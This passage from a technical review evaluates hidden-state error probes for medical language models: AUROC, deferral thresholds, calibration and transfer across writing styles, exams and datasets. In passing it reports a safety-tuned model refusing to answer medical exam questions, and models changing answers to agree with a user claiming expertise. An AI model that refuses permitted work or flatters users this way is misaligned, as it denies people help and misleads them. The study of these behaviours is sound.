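Hardy and colleagues trained the probe on 231 patients and tested it on 58 others. It reached an AUROC of 0.875 overall and 0.896 on findings that would require clinical action. The best rival method, RadFlag, which checks whether other sampled reports support the finding, reached 0.800, and token entropy reached 0.736. A simpler version of the probe that scored each token separately and averaged the results reached 0.868, so the attention network contributed little. Averaged over all possible shares of findings released without review, 6.4% of all findings were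 both wrong and released when the probe was used, compared with 9.9% for RadFlag.

The probe's performance varies widely around the overall figure, depending on the type of finding. Hardy and colleagues computed F1 for common keywords, using only findings whose scores were in the top or bottom quarter, where the probe should be most reliable. F1 was 0.91 for pneumonia and 0.84 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), but only 0.62 for pneumothorax and 0.58 for tubes. The low scores for these last two matter because Hardy and colleagues include tension pneumothorax and a misplaced breathing tube among their examples of emergencies. A modest change of threshold would not fix the problem, since the probe's scores for these findings are already near the extremes. In one test case, MedVersa wrongly ruled out a consolidation (an area of lung filled with fluid or other material), and the probe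 gave the statement an error score of only 0.08.

The figure for findings that require action also depends on GPT-4o's severity ratings. A clinician checked 60 of these ratings and judged that 8 of the 30 findings GPT-4o had placed outside the two actionable categories belonged in them. The clinician agreed that the other 30 were all actionable.

In *Reverse Probing*, Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026) look for errors in individual tokens. They used 200 discharge summaries for patients of a Boston hospital, half written by doctors and half by a language model. Two medical experts had marked every phrase that the hospital record did not support. A model with fixed weights processes each summary twice, once with the record and once without. Adding the record should make supported tokens more likely and change the probability of unsupported tokens less. A classifier combines this change in probability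 with hundreds of other features, including the size of the hidden states, the attention to the record and the probabilities of neighbouring tokens.

The model reads summaries that it didn't write, so this isn't strictly an error probe. The most consistently useful feature was how much the record changed the model's output scores, which means the method doesn't rely mainly on hidden states either.

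The results show how AUROC can flatter a detector of rare errors. With OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model, and the same type of classifier, Xiao and colleagues got these figures:

| | Doctor-written summaries | Generated summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported tokens | 7.3% | 2.05% |
| AUROC | 0.883 | 0.936 |
| AUPRC | 0.498 | 0.289 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average share of flags that are right as the threshold varies. Guessing would score about 0.07 on the doctor-written summaries and 0.02 on the generated ones. The AUROC is higher for the generated summaries, but the flags are less reliable because errors are rarer. For example, if 2.05% of tokens are unsupported, and a threshold flags 80% of those and 10% of supported tokens, only about one flag in seven is right.

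The method still did much better than most alternatives. Its best AUPRC on doctor-written summaries was 0.602, with Mistral-7B, while the best of eight rival methods reached 0.092 with the same model. The advantage almost disappeared for Llama 3.1 70B on generated summaries, where the method scored 0.194 and the best rival scored 0.183. Xiao and colleagues suggest that large models may be more overconfident, and that they may have sampled too few layers for such a deep model.

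Each test set contained only 20 summaries. The generated summaries average 1.14 unsupported phrases each, so each result depends on about 23 phrases. A clinic would struggle to use token scores to decide which summaries to release. Even if a threshold flagged only 1% of supported tokens, most summaries would contain a false flag and go to review. A more plausible use is to highlight doubtful phrases for someone who is already reading the summary.

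### Medical questions, before and after the answer

Exam questions have clear answers and are plentiful, so they allow more precise comparisons. Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) used them in *HARISSA* to test when a probe should read the hidden state. They trained probes on 10,178 questions from MedQA and the same number from MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. The base model was Qwen 3.5 4B, which can reason at length before it answers or reply more directly. One probe read the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, and another read the last token of the answer. As a control, a separate classifier was given only the text of the question.

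| AUROC | Question text only | Before the answer | After the answer | After the answer, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, direct | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| MedQA, long reasoning | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| MedMCQA, direct | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| MedMCQA, long reasoning | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

On MedQA, a probe that read the model's hidden state before it answered did only slightly better than guessing. The hidden state at that stage can reflect how hard the question is and what relevant knowledge the model has, but not which answer it will give. A hospital that wants to catch errors should therefore run the probe after the model answers. Running it beforehand is more useful for saving time, because the system can skip attempts that are likely to fail.

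For the last column, Alkiek and colleagues fine-tuned the base model so that its hidden states would predict correctness. This raised the AUROC for direct MedQA answers from 0.72 to 0.84 and changed answer accuracy by at most 1.7 points on any task. A hospital using this method would be deploying a modified model that needs its own validation, rather than adding a probe to an unchanged one.

Alkiek and colleagues then used the fine-tuned probe to defer answers. The system first answers directly. If the probe gives that answer too low a probability of being correct, the system reasons at length and answers again, and it defers the question if the second answer also scores too low. On MedQA, it deferred 8.7% of questions, and wrong answers fell from 14.3% to 9.7% of all questions, which left an error rate of 10.6% among released answers. Just over half of the deferred answers were wrong, so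 reviewers' time would be well spent. On MedMCQA, deferring 23.7% of questions cut the error rate among released answers from 31.5% to 22.8%.

A second version of the system, which could choose among four sizes of Qwen, deferred no medical questions to a human, although 18.2% of its MedQA answers and 39.8% of its MedMCQA answers were wrong. The cause was the deferral threshold rather than the probes, which had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.85. Alkiek and colleagues had reused the threshold for trying a larger model, chosen to balance accuracy against speed, and it was too lenient to send any of these answers to a human.

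Probes can also supply the answer itself. *Probing Hidden States for Calibrated, Alignment-Resistant Predictions in LLMs* introduces PING, a software package that trains small probes to predict answers from the hidden states of an unchanged model. On benchmarks that include MedMCQA, PING was at least as accurate as the model's generated answers and reduced expected calibration error by up to 96%. A safety-tuned model scored zero on MedMCQA because it refused to give medical information, but the probes recovered 87% of the lost performance.

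As with the diagnosis probes described earlier, these probabilities apply to the answer options, so they must be converted into error scores for what the model writes. If the probe gives option B a probability of 0.9 and the system releases B, the estimated chance of error is 10%. If the model writes C instead, the estimated chance of error is one minus the probability of C. The "up to 96%" figure is the best result across models and benchmarks, so a hospital can't assume that its own model would improve as much.

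### Why a good AUROC can miss a strict error target

A hospital would probably choose an error rate it can tolerate, then look for a threshold that achieves it. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested how often this works. They gave four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions made open-ended). They used another language model to judge the answers.

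Phillips and colleagues used 70% of the questions in each dataset to train the probe, 15% to set the threshold and 15% for testing. They tried target error rates from 5% to 30% among released outputs. For each target, they chose the most lenient threshold that met it on the threshold-setting questions, then measured the error rate on the test questions. Their main summary measure, target calibration error, is the average gap between the target and measured error rates.

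Some wrong answers have low entropy. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is zero, as it would be for a well-known fact, so no entropy threshold can separate the two. Suppose 40% of answers have zero entropy and 15% of those are wrong. Then no threshold can bring the error rate among released answers below 15% unless the hospital defers every answer or finds a second signal.

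Qwen3 4B showed this pattern on TriviaQA. Many of its answers, right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero, but a probe on the hidden states gave them a range of error scores, often higher for the wrong answers. With Ministral 8B on BioASQ, the entropy methods could not bring the error below 15% while still releasing a useful share of answers, but adding the probe made this possible. However, when Phillips and colleagues added the probe to semantic entropy, the average gap between target and result fell only from 7.1 to 6.1 percentage points.

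AUROC gives little warning of such problems because it counts all pairs of right and wrong answers equally, whereas a strict target depends only on the answers with the lowest error scores. It also ignores how often the model is wrong to begin with. The probe for Gemma 3 4B had almost the same AUROC on two datasets:

| Gemma 3 4B with a probe | TriviaQA | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before deferral | 44.4% | 82.7% |
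| AUROC of the probe | 0.752 | 0.755 |
| Average gap between target and result | 7.4 points | 65.7 points |

The gap on MedicalQA equals the metric's value when the system releases nothing. The odds formula from the theory section explains the difference between MedicalQA and TriviaQA. To reach even the loosest target of 30%, a threshold has to cut the odds of error about elevenfold on MedicalQA but less than twofold on TriviaQA, so an AUROC of 0.75 can be enough on TriviaQA and still be useless on MedicalQA.

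Sample size is another reason for missed targets. Phillips and colleagues set each threshold with 150 questions and made no allowance for chance. A threshold that releases a fifth of the answers leaves only 30 for estimating the error rate. Even if none were wrong, it would take 59 to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. The observed rate in a sample of 30 can easily be low by chance, and choosing the most lenient threshold that meets the target makes this more likely.

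These were small models with high error rates. Stronger models would start with lower odds of error, which makes any given target easier to reach. But a hospital would want a stricter target than 30%, so it would still have to check the error rate among released outputs directly.

### How much the hidden states contribute

Most of the comparisons so far give the probe an advantage, because only the probe is trained on labels. Hardy and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of MedVersa's findings that GPT-4o had labelled, while RadFlag and token entropy used none of those labels. Some of the probe's lead may come from learning which kinds of statement MedVersa tends to get wrong, which a classifier could also learn from the text alone.

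The study by Li and colleagues described earlier is a fairer test, because it compares the probe with a detector that was also trained on labels. Both of its tasks are about cybersecurity rather than medicine. In one, the model recalls identifiers for attack techniques and software weaknesses, and in the other it answers multiple-choice questions.

Adding hidden states raised AUROC by between 0.0016 and 0.060. The gain was smallest for Qwen2.5 7B on the identifier task. Hidden states alone reached an AUROC of 0.944 there, but a detector that used only the identifier the model had written reached 0.983, which left little room for improvement. The largest gain, for Llama 3.1 8B on multiple choice, fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when the comparison detector also used the model's full response. The measured value of hidden states therefore depends on how thoroughly the comparison detector uses the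 output.

Phillips and colleagues' results allow a rougher version of this test on medical questions. The table averages their AUROC figures over the four models. Sequence likelihood, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, requires no extra samples, whereas semantic entropy requires ten.

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
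| Sequence likelihood and probe | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy and probe | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Adding a probe to sequence likelihood helped on all three datasets. Adding it to semantic entropy helped slightly on trivia and slightly lowered the average on both medical datasets. These last differences are well within the noise for 150 test questions. Results also varied by model: on MedicalQA, Gemma rose from 0.70 to 0.79 and Ministral fell from 0.77 to 0.63. An extra signal shouldn't make a well-fitted detector much worse. A likely cause of such drops is that Phillips and colleagues trained the combined score on the same questions as the probe, which makes the probe look more reliable than it is. They acknowledge this bias but consider it mild.

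On this evidence, a probe is a substitute for repeated sampling in medical question answering that needs less computation, and it may add little for a hospital that can run the repeated samples. Consistent with this, Alkiek and colleagues found that when they deferred 10% of answers, their probe left fewer errors than the usual confidence signals in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, which used the medical dataset MedMCQA with four model sizes, sequence likelihood did about one percentage point better.

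Some benchmarks also make probes look better than they are. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. In four of these, including the medical set MedHallu, the prompt supplies both a correct and a false answer instead of having the model produce one, so a detector can succeed by picking up differences in wording. Their control, which uses only the word overlap between the false answer and the reference answer, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular general benchmark, and 0.71 on MedHallu. One method that compares hidden states scored 1.00 on MedHallu, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute to how the dataset was built. When the control scores well on a dataset, a probe's high score there could also come from wording, though this doesn't prove that it does.

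The other two datasets contain freely generated responses, and neither is specifically clinical. On HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, the only methods that reliably beat chance were two probes trained on labels, Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 design (AUROC 0.911) and Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own (0.915). On RAGTruth, where the model has to stay faithful to source passages, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

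RAGTruth resembles clinical summarization more closely than exam questions do, so the failure there is worrying. However, the test set had only about 100 responses, so a useless detector could easily score anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62, and a weak signal could go unnoticed. Xiao and colleagues may have gotten better results on discharge summaries because they compared the model's output with and without the source, which most probes don't do.

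The exam results are less open to this criticism. Alkiek and colleagues' probes assess answers that the model wrote itself, and their question-only control scored just 0.54 on MedQA, so question difficulty can't account for an AUROC of 0.84. A control that also used the model's written answer would be a stricter test.

### Detecting an error without correcting it

Steering tries to correct a model's answer by pushing its hidden states along a chosen direction, such as one that a probe has found to separate wrong outputs from right ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu suggest that their probe's weights could be used this way. The May 2026 study *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* tried steering on failures in medical reasoning. A probe could detect the failures, but adding fixed vectors to the hidden states did not correct them.

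A probe can detect errors using any pattern that tends to accompany them, but changing that pattern doesn't necessarily change the computation that caused the errors. A fixed vector also can't contain the right diagnosis for every patient. Deferral is less demanding because the probe only has to identify doubtful cases, and the clinician works out the answer.

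## Experiments that change the writing style, specialty or source of the text

A probe that picks out doubtful cases on one dataset may fail on another. The cause of the fall in AUROC is not obvious, because two datasets usually differ in several ways at once, such as question wording, the diseases covered and who wrote the wrong answers. Mishra and colleagues tried to change one thing at a time. Their probe again judges supplied exam answers rather than the model's own.

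### The same facts in four styles

Mishra and colleagues paired each of 500 MedQA questions with its correct answer and one wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles, which gave 4,000 items. The model needed an example of how to keep a wrong answer wrong, because otherwise it silently corrected the medical mistakes and made the labels incorrect.

The base models, which had 2 to 8 billion parameters, were Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and two Gemma models. For each model, the team trained probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100 questions in all four styles.

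| Style | Example | Mean AUROC, trained on textbook prose | Mean AUROC, trained on the same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | "What is the most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure?" | 0.775 | 0.78 |
| Patient | "My dad was told he has right-sided heart failure, what usually causes it?" | 0.728 | 0.79 |
| Colloquial | "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" | 0.696 | 0.73 |
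| Clinical note | "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" | 0.631 | 0.68 |

AUROC fell by 0.095 on average in the three unfamiliar styles. With every model, probes did worst on clinical notes, which are the closest of the four styles to hospital records. The change of style explains only part of this, because right and wrong answers are harder to tell apart in shorthand to begin with. Even a probe trained on clinical notes reached an AUROC of only 0.68 on them (last column).

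The average fall of 0.095 is also optimistic, because the team used the test questions to pick the best layer separately for each style. A hospital would have to choose one layer in advance. When the team chose the layer using only textbook prose, the average fall grew to 0.160, leaving an AUROC of about 0.62.

Training on a mixture of all four styles recovered 0.061 on average in the three non-textbook styles and lowered performance on textbook prose by at most about 0.03. The gain was largest for clinical notes with Gemma 3 4B and Llama, at 0.12 to 0.13. But variety itself seems to matter little, because a probe trained only on patient language did as well on average across the four test styles (0.728) as one trained on the mixture (0.729).

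A language model's imitation of a patient may differ from how patients really write, so the team also tested the probes on 84 questions that members of the public had posted on Reddit. The probes trained on textbook prose reached an AUROC of 0.695 with Qwen and 0.680 with Llama, close to their results on the imitated styles. The AUROC was 0.606 with Gemma 3 4B and 0.542 with Gemma 2 2B, the last of which is compatible with chance. People wrote the questions, but Sonnet produced the answers by extracting each correct one from a clinician's reply and changing a few words to make the wrong one.

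A hospital worried about changes in writing style could also consider P(True), which matched the probe on Qwen and Llama. Its performance fell by only 0.063 on average when the style changed, and a vendor could supply the scores without giving the hospital access to hidden states.

### Changing the specialty

Specialty labels exist for 351 of the 500 questions. Mishra and colleagues kept the textbook style, trained probes on seven of the 15 specialties and tested them on the other eight, then repeated this with another four random splits. Mean AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.784 to 0.753.

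The probe's AUROC still varied by specialty, from 0.71 in rheumatology to 0.86 in nephrology, pooled over models and styles. The team suggests that words like "creatinine" make kidney questions distinctive, while rheumatology shares symptoms such as fatigue and joint pain with other fields. If the two departments used probes with these AUROCs and sent the same share of correct answers to review, rheumatology would usually miss a larger share of its wrong answers.

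### Moving to another exam

AUROC fell most when the exam changed. The average for probes trained on MedQA fell by 0.12 to 0.65 on MMLU-medical, which consists of medical questions from a broad academic benchmark, and by 0.21 to 0.56 on MedMCQA, the entrance exam. On MedMCQA, AUROC ranged from 0.52 with the smallest model to 0.60 with Llama. Probes trained on MedMCQA also transferred poorly to MedQA, with an average AUROC of 0.607.

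If the style and exam comparisons both use the layer chosen on textbook prose, the fall from a change of style is 0.16, which is more than the 0.12 for MMLU-medical and less than the 0.21 for MedMCQA. Mishra and colleagues describe the MedMCQA fall as roughly twice the style fall, but they used that layer only for the exam comparison and used the best layer for each style in the style comparison.

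Question format does not seem to explain the probes' low AUROC on MedMCQA. MedQA questions usually describe a patient at length, while MedMCQA questions can be as short as "Concentric teeth bite mark on forearm, what to do next?" Sonnet expanded 100 MedMCQA questions into MedQA-style cases by adding an age, a history and examination findings, without changing the answers. Average question length rose from 14 words to 58, but AUROC was 0.559, compared with 0.561 for the full set of original questions. The probes also did better on MMLU-medical's short clinical knowledge questions (0.72) than on its long professional medicine questions (0.65), even though the long ones look more like MedQA.

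When Sonnet rewrote the answers as well, AUROC rose to 0.727, so the cause probably lies in the answers. Mishra and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by elimination. They think the most plausible cause is how the exam's authors wrote the wrong options, but they did not test this directly.

Some of the 0.21 fall may also come from losing clues that Sonnet introduced when it rewrote the MedQA items. Sonnet tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, so a classifier that only counts words gets an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten MedQA items, compared with 0.52 on the original MedMCQA items. Probes trained and tested on MedQA's original answers averaged only 0.653. A test that used the original wording on both exams would show how much of the fall remains. The wording clues that Hussain and Kantarcioglu found in MedHallu have a similar origin, since GPT-4 could see the reference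 answer when it wrote the dataset's answer pairs.

### What a fixed threshold does when the style changes

AUROC fell only moderately when the writing style changed, but the best cutoff for separating right from wrong answers moved across almost the whole scale. The score in this study is the probability that an answer is correct, so a clinic would flag answers that score below the cutoff for human review. For Llama, the cutoff that maximised the share of correct answers released plus the share of wrong answers flagged was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patient language, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on colloquial text.

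We can calculate the flag rates at a fixed cutoff of 0.5 from the accuracy and F1 that Mishra and colleagues report, to show what this would mean in a clinic. The last two rows assume that 10% of outputs are wrong, as at site A.

| Llama 3 8B, cutoff 0.5 | Textbook | Patient | Clinical note | Colloquial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 74% | 78% | 35% | 81% |
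| Correct answers flagged | 26% | 49% | 16% | 55% |
| Outputs deferred | 31% | 52% | 18% | 58% |
| Error among released outputs | 3.8% | 4.6% | 7.9% | 4.5% |

With clinical notes, as at site C, the review workload falls by almost half while the error among released outputs rises; here it doubles. The AUROC is almost the same for colloquial text, but the main problem there is that more than half of all outputs go to review.

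The best cutoff for clinical notes would lower the error rate among released outputs to 4.6%, but the clinic would have to review about 50% of outputs instead of 18%. This is because the probe ranks answers in notes less accurately, and changing the cutoff doesn't improve the ranking.

These numbers come from 200 test items per style. The cutoffs also exaggerate the instability somewhat, because the team used the best layer for each style and chose each cutoff on the test items themselves. The best cutoff for a single installed probe might vary less between styles.

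The scores were poorly calibrated in every style. Mean ECE was 0.34 before correction, 0.23 after isotonic regression and 0.14 after Platt scaling. With Platt scaling, only one of the 16 combinations of model and style met the target of an ECE below 0.05. That target was hardly realistic, because with ten bins and about 100 items left for the final test, even a perfectly calibrated score would typically show an ECE of around 0.1 by chance. The uncorrected mean of 0.34 is far too high to be due to chance. A likely reason is that the probes had thousands of weights and only 800 training items, which tends to push scores towards 0 or 1.

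### Detectors trained on a model's own answers

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on the base models' own mistakes. The detectors are ordinary logistic regressions, except that they read the activations of neurons inside a layer instead of the hidden state that the layer outputs. The team trained one detector on each of four datasets and tested each detector on all four. The datasets are the exams MedQA and MedMCQA and two sets of biomedical research questions from PubMedQA, one labelled by experts and one generated automatically.

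These are the AUROCs for BioMistral 7B, a model with extra training on biomedical papers. Rows show the training data and columns the test data.

| BioMistral 7B | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA, automatic | PubMedQA, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| MedQA | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| PubMedQA, automatic | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| PubMedQA, expert | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

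The detector with the highest AUROC on its own dataset, 0.95, is no better than chance on either exam, so a hospital that chose by that figure would have picked a detector that failed to transfer. The detector may have learned a regularity of its own dataset, such as which answer is usually correct there.

Vankadaru and colleagues found better transfer between the two exams with Llama 3.1 8B. A detector trained on the model's MedQA answers reached 0.82 on MedMCQA, compared with 0.86 for one trained on MedMCQA itself. Mishra and colleagues got only 0.60 when they moved a probe between the same exams with Llama 3 8B. The studies differ in several ways, so it is hard to say why. Vankadaru and colleagues had around 10,000 MedQA questions instead of 400, and their detector predicts the model's own mistakes, so it may depend less on which wrong options the exam writers chose. Their result shows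 that poor transfer between these exams isn't inevitable, but their Llama detectors trained on PubMedQA still reached only 0.54 to 0.59 on the exams.

Error rates varied as much as rankings. Llama was wrong on 1.8% of the automatic PubMedQA questions and 29% of the MedQA questions, and rates across all the models ranged from about 2% to 75%. A threshold set on one of these datasets and used on another would have the same problem as at site B.

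This variation also inflates AUROCs computed on pooled data. Across all four datasets, the detectors reached 0.80 for Meditron and 0.77 for PMC-LLaMA, two older medical models. Calculated from the published counts, a classifier that scored each question only by its dataset's error rate would reach 0.77 for Meditron and 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA. On the exams alone, these two models' detectors scored only 0.58 to 0.61. A vendor that pools data from hospitals with different error rates could likewise report a good AUROC for a probe that mostly detects which hospital a case came from. Dataset differences explain less of the result for Llama, since the dataset alone gives 0.67 and the detector reached 0.86.

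The pooled detectors had ECEs of 0.02 to 0.04, much lower than those of Mishra and colleagues' probes. The detectors had roughly 21,000 examples per model, which supports the idea that the probes in the smaller study were poorly calibrated because they had too little training data. A detector that is well calibrated on the pooled set may still be poorly calibrated on individual datasets within it.

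### Record layouts and other languages

None of the test text so far comes from a patient's record. The exam studies use short English questions with clear answers and models of at most 8 billion parameters, and even the clinical notes in the study of writing styles are rewritten exam questions. In a hospital, the same facts can appear in a table or in prose, and under different headings depending on the note template. A low haemoglobin might be a number in a table, far from its column heading, or the word "anaemic" in a sentence. The hidden state depends on all the preceding text, so a new layout could change every probe score even if the patient and the model's answer stay the same.

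There appear to be no published tests of how a change in record layout affects error probes. A fairly simple experiment would present the same records in two layouts and compare the share of errors that a fixed threshold flags in each. The result would be easier to interpret than a comparison between hospitals, where some measurements may be missing altogether.

The closest evidence comes from changes to the prompt. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to recognise true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." They presented each statement either alone or after a question asking whether it was correct. For simple facts, the weights of the two resulting probes were almost perpendicular, so the probes relied on largely different patterns. At some layers, a probe trained on bare statements did much worse when the question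 was added. Even a new instruction in the prompt is therefore a reason for a hospital to recheck the threshold.

More researchers have studied changes of language. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports that detectors trained on English did significantly worse in other languages, while training on several languages together brought performance close to that of same-language training. The paper explains that this can happen even when a detector separates correct and wrong outputs well within each language, because a threshold set in English can misclassify almost everything in another language.

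*CrossHallu* (2026) transfers detectors between English and Arabic, and *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) trains them on Hindi or English and tests them on a mixture of the two. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) translates existing questions and answers into French, Bangla and Amharic and keeps the original labels. This isolates the effect of language, but it doesn't test the mistakes a model would make if it answered in Amharic. A hospital whose staff write in two languages would need to check for such mistakes separately.

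### The dispute over a "truth direction"

These experiments stem from a disagreement about what probes detect. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. If models represent truth along one stable direction, a probe that finds it should work on any topic and in any style. Otherwise, the probe may be relying on something that is only correlated with truth in its training data.

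Marks and Tegmark made the original case for such a direction in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), using Llama 2 models and simple statements. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons were over 95% accurate at judging translations of Spanish words. They also changed hidden states along the probe's direction to see whether the model would treat false statements as true. With the 13-billion-parameter model and their best probe, this moved the model's answers 85% of the way to its answers for true statements. They acknowledge that such simple facts can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

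Their preferred probe is the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements. Mishra and colleagues also tried it, and on clinical notes it scored about 0.07 higher than logistic regression, possibly because it fits the peculiarities of textbook prose less closely.

Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), objected that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing "not". A probe might, for example, have learned that "Paris" and "France" belong together, which would help it recognize true statements but also lead it to label "Paris is not in France" as true. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler replied in *Truth Is Universal* (2024) that models use two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that reverses when a statement is negated.

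Poulis and colleagues found that whether a probe transfers from positive to negated statements depends on the layer. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on positive statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions, meaning it ranked almost every pair of true and false statements backwards. By the middle layers, a probe trained the same way worked on both positive and negated statements. They conclude that Bürger and colleagues had examined a layer where the model was partway through this change.

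But using a later layer doesn't solve the problem in medicine. Mishra and colleagues examined the most confident errors of a probe on layer 29 of Llama's 32. In one, the probe gave a 0.000 probability of being correct to a correct statement that bromocriptine was not the likely cause of a patient's symptoms. They examined only the worst cases, so this doesn't show how common the mistake is. But radiology reports often state that something is absent, and a probe with this weakness would send many correct statements to review.

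Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order or translation, and then trained new probes on the altered text. AUROC still fell, so the hidden states themselves must separate true from false less clearly when text looks unfamiliar. But negation did little harm once a nonlinear probe was trained on negated statements, which suggests that better training data can fix the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found.

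In the study by Mishra and colleagues, probes trained and tested on clinical notes did worse than probes trained and tested on textbook prose, as Haller and colleagues would predict. Mishra and colleagues present their results on style as evidence against this kind of brittleness, but the result for clinical notes fits it fairly well. More varied training can't fully fix the weaker performance on notes.

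Orgad and colleagues found that probes transfer mainly between tasks that need similar skills. MedQA and MedMCQA both test medical knowledge with four-option questions, yet a probe failed to transfer between them in one of two studies. Apparent similarity between tasks is therefore a poor basis for assuming that a probe will transfer.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that general and specialised truth directions exist side by side, and that a probe trained on one kind of text picks up a mixture of them. Probes trained on facts, definitions, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on one another's texts, but did little better than chance when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all these cases together did well on all of them, so there was a general direction that training on a single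 kind of text hadn't found. The failure on answers changed to agree with the user matters in a clinic because doctors often mention the diagnosis they suspect when they ask a question.

These findings make an all-or-nothing position in the dispute hard to defend. They also concern statements the model reads, and Poulis and colleagues treat the correctness of a model's own output as a separate question. Even if a universal truth direction existed, scores along it could still shift, so it wouldn't settle where to set a threshold.

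Ying and colleagues found that the similarity between two probes' directions predicted transfer well. Their measure gives more weight to the dimensions in which the test data vary most, and it explained 98% of the variation in AUROC when they moved a probe to another dataset. But it requires a probe trained on the new dataset as well as the old one. A hospital would therefore have to collect local labels, and with those it could measure the old probe's AUROC directly.

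## Experiments on setting thresholds with a site's own labels

A hospital with local labels can use them all to set a threshold for the probe it already has, or use some to retrain the probe and the rest to set the threshold. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared these options on questions about medical images. For each option, they measured how many answers a site could release while certifying, with 95% confidence, that the error rate among released answers was below a limit, usually 20%.

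### Probes trained on photographs and used on scans

The base models were five general-purpose open-weight vision-language models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. They answered questions from SLAKE (2,094 questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images), PATH-VQA (6,111 questions about pathology images) and GMAI-MMBench (21,748 multiple-choice questions from many specialties). Their average error rates were 39% on SLAKE, 53% on GMAI-MMBench and about 60% on PATH-VQA, all much higher than the 10% at site A.

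Four of the nine confidence signals were error probes, including Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 design. The other five used token probabilities or asked the model further questions. The team trained each probe on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs, so using it on medical images tested whether it transferred. The retraining experiments used two of the probes, BICR and InternalInspector. BICR is a small network that reads a hidden state from the last layer, and InternalInspector is a larger one that reads a stack of internal states. Half of each question set was the pool of local labels, and the other half was the test set.

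Before any retraining, neither ranking nor calibration predicted how many answers a certified threshold could release. On GMAI-MMBench, BICR and token entropy had almost the same AUROC (0.627 and 0.625), but BICR released 2.1% of answers and token entropy 7.1%. On SLAKE, InternalInspector had an ECE of only 0.03 and released 7.6%, while token entropy, which isn't a probability, released 11.5%. Here too, the share released depends on how many errors remain among the most confident answers.

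### Three ways to set the threshold

A hospital with no labels could pick a round number as its threshold. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried releasing every answer that a probe rated at least 80% likely to be correct. This rule released at least one answer in 28 combinations of model, question set and probe, and in 12 of them more than 20% of the released answers were wrong. With BICR, only 2.5% of the SLAKE answers released for Qwen3-VL-8B were wrong, compared with 72% of the PATH-VQA answers released for LLaVA-NeXT-13B. Without labels, a hospital can't tell whether its own error rate is low or high.

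A site with its own labels can use Learn-then-Test to certify a threshold. The table shows the share of answers released at a 20% limit when the team used all the labels to set the threshold, and when they used half to retrain the probe from scratch. The same threshold applies to all five models, and each figure is an average over five random samples of labels.

| | SLAKE, 1,000 labels | GMAI-MMBench, 2,500 labels | PATH-VQA, 2,500 labels |
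|---|---|---|---|
| BICR, threshold only | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| BICR, retrained | 37.6% | 9.3% | 11.4% |
| InternalInspector, threshold only | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| InternalInspector, retrained | 18.4% | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| Token entropy, threshold only | 11.3% | 5.0% | 0% |

With 250 labels or fewer, no shared threshold passed on any question set. With 500 SLAKE labels, retrained BICR released 9.8% on average, but only two of the five samples produced a certified threshold. On PATH-VQA, no threshold passed with an even split until the budget reached 2,500 labels.

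The rise from 6.8% to 37.6% overstates what retraining would do for most hospitals, because a hospital would normally run one model and set a threshold just for it. When each model has its own threshold, the average released share on SLAKE rises from about 25% to 40%. Part of the larger gain comes from putting the five models' scores on a common scale. Platt scaling, fitted separately to each model, can't improve the ranking within a model, yet it raised BICR's released share under a shared threshold to 15.0%. Isotonic regression reached only 11.8%, possibly because it overfits small samples, as Mishra and colleagues suspect it did in their study.

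### When to leave the probe alone

Results for single models show that retraining can also waste labels. These are the shares of SLAKE answers released with BICR at a 20% limit:

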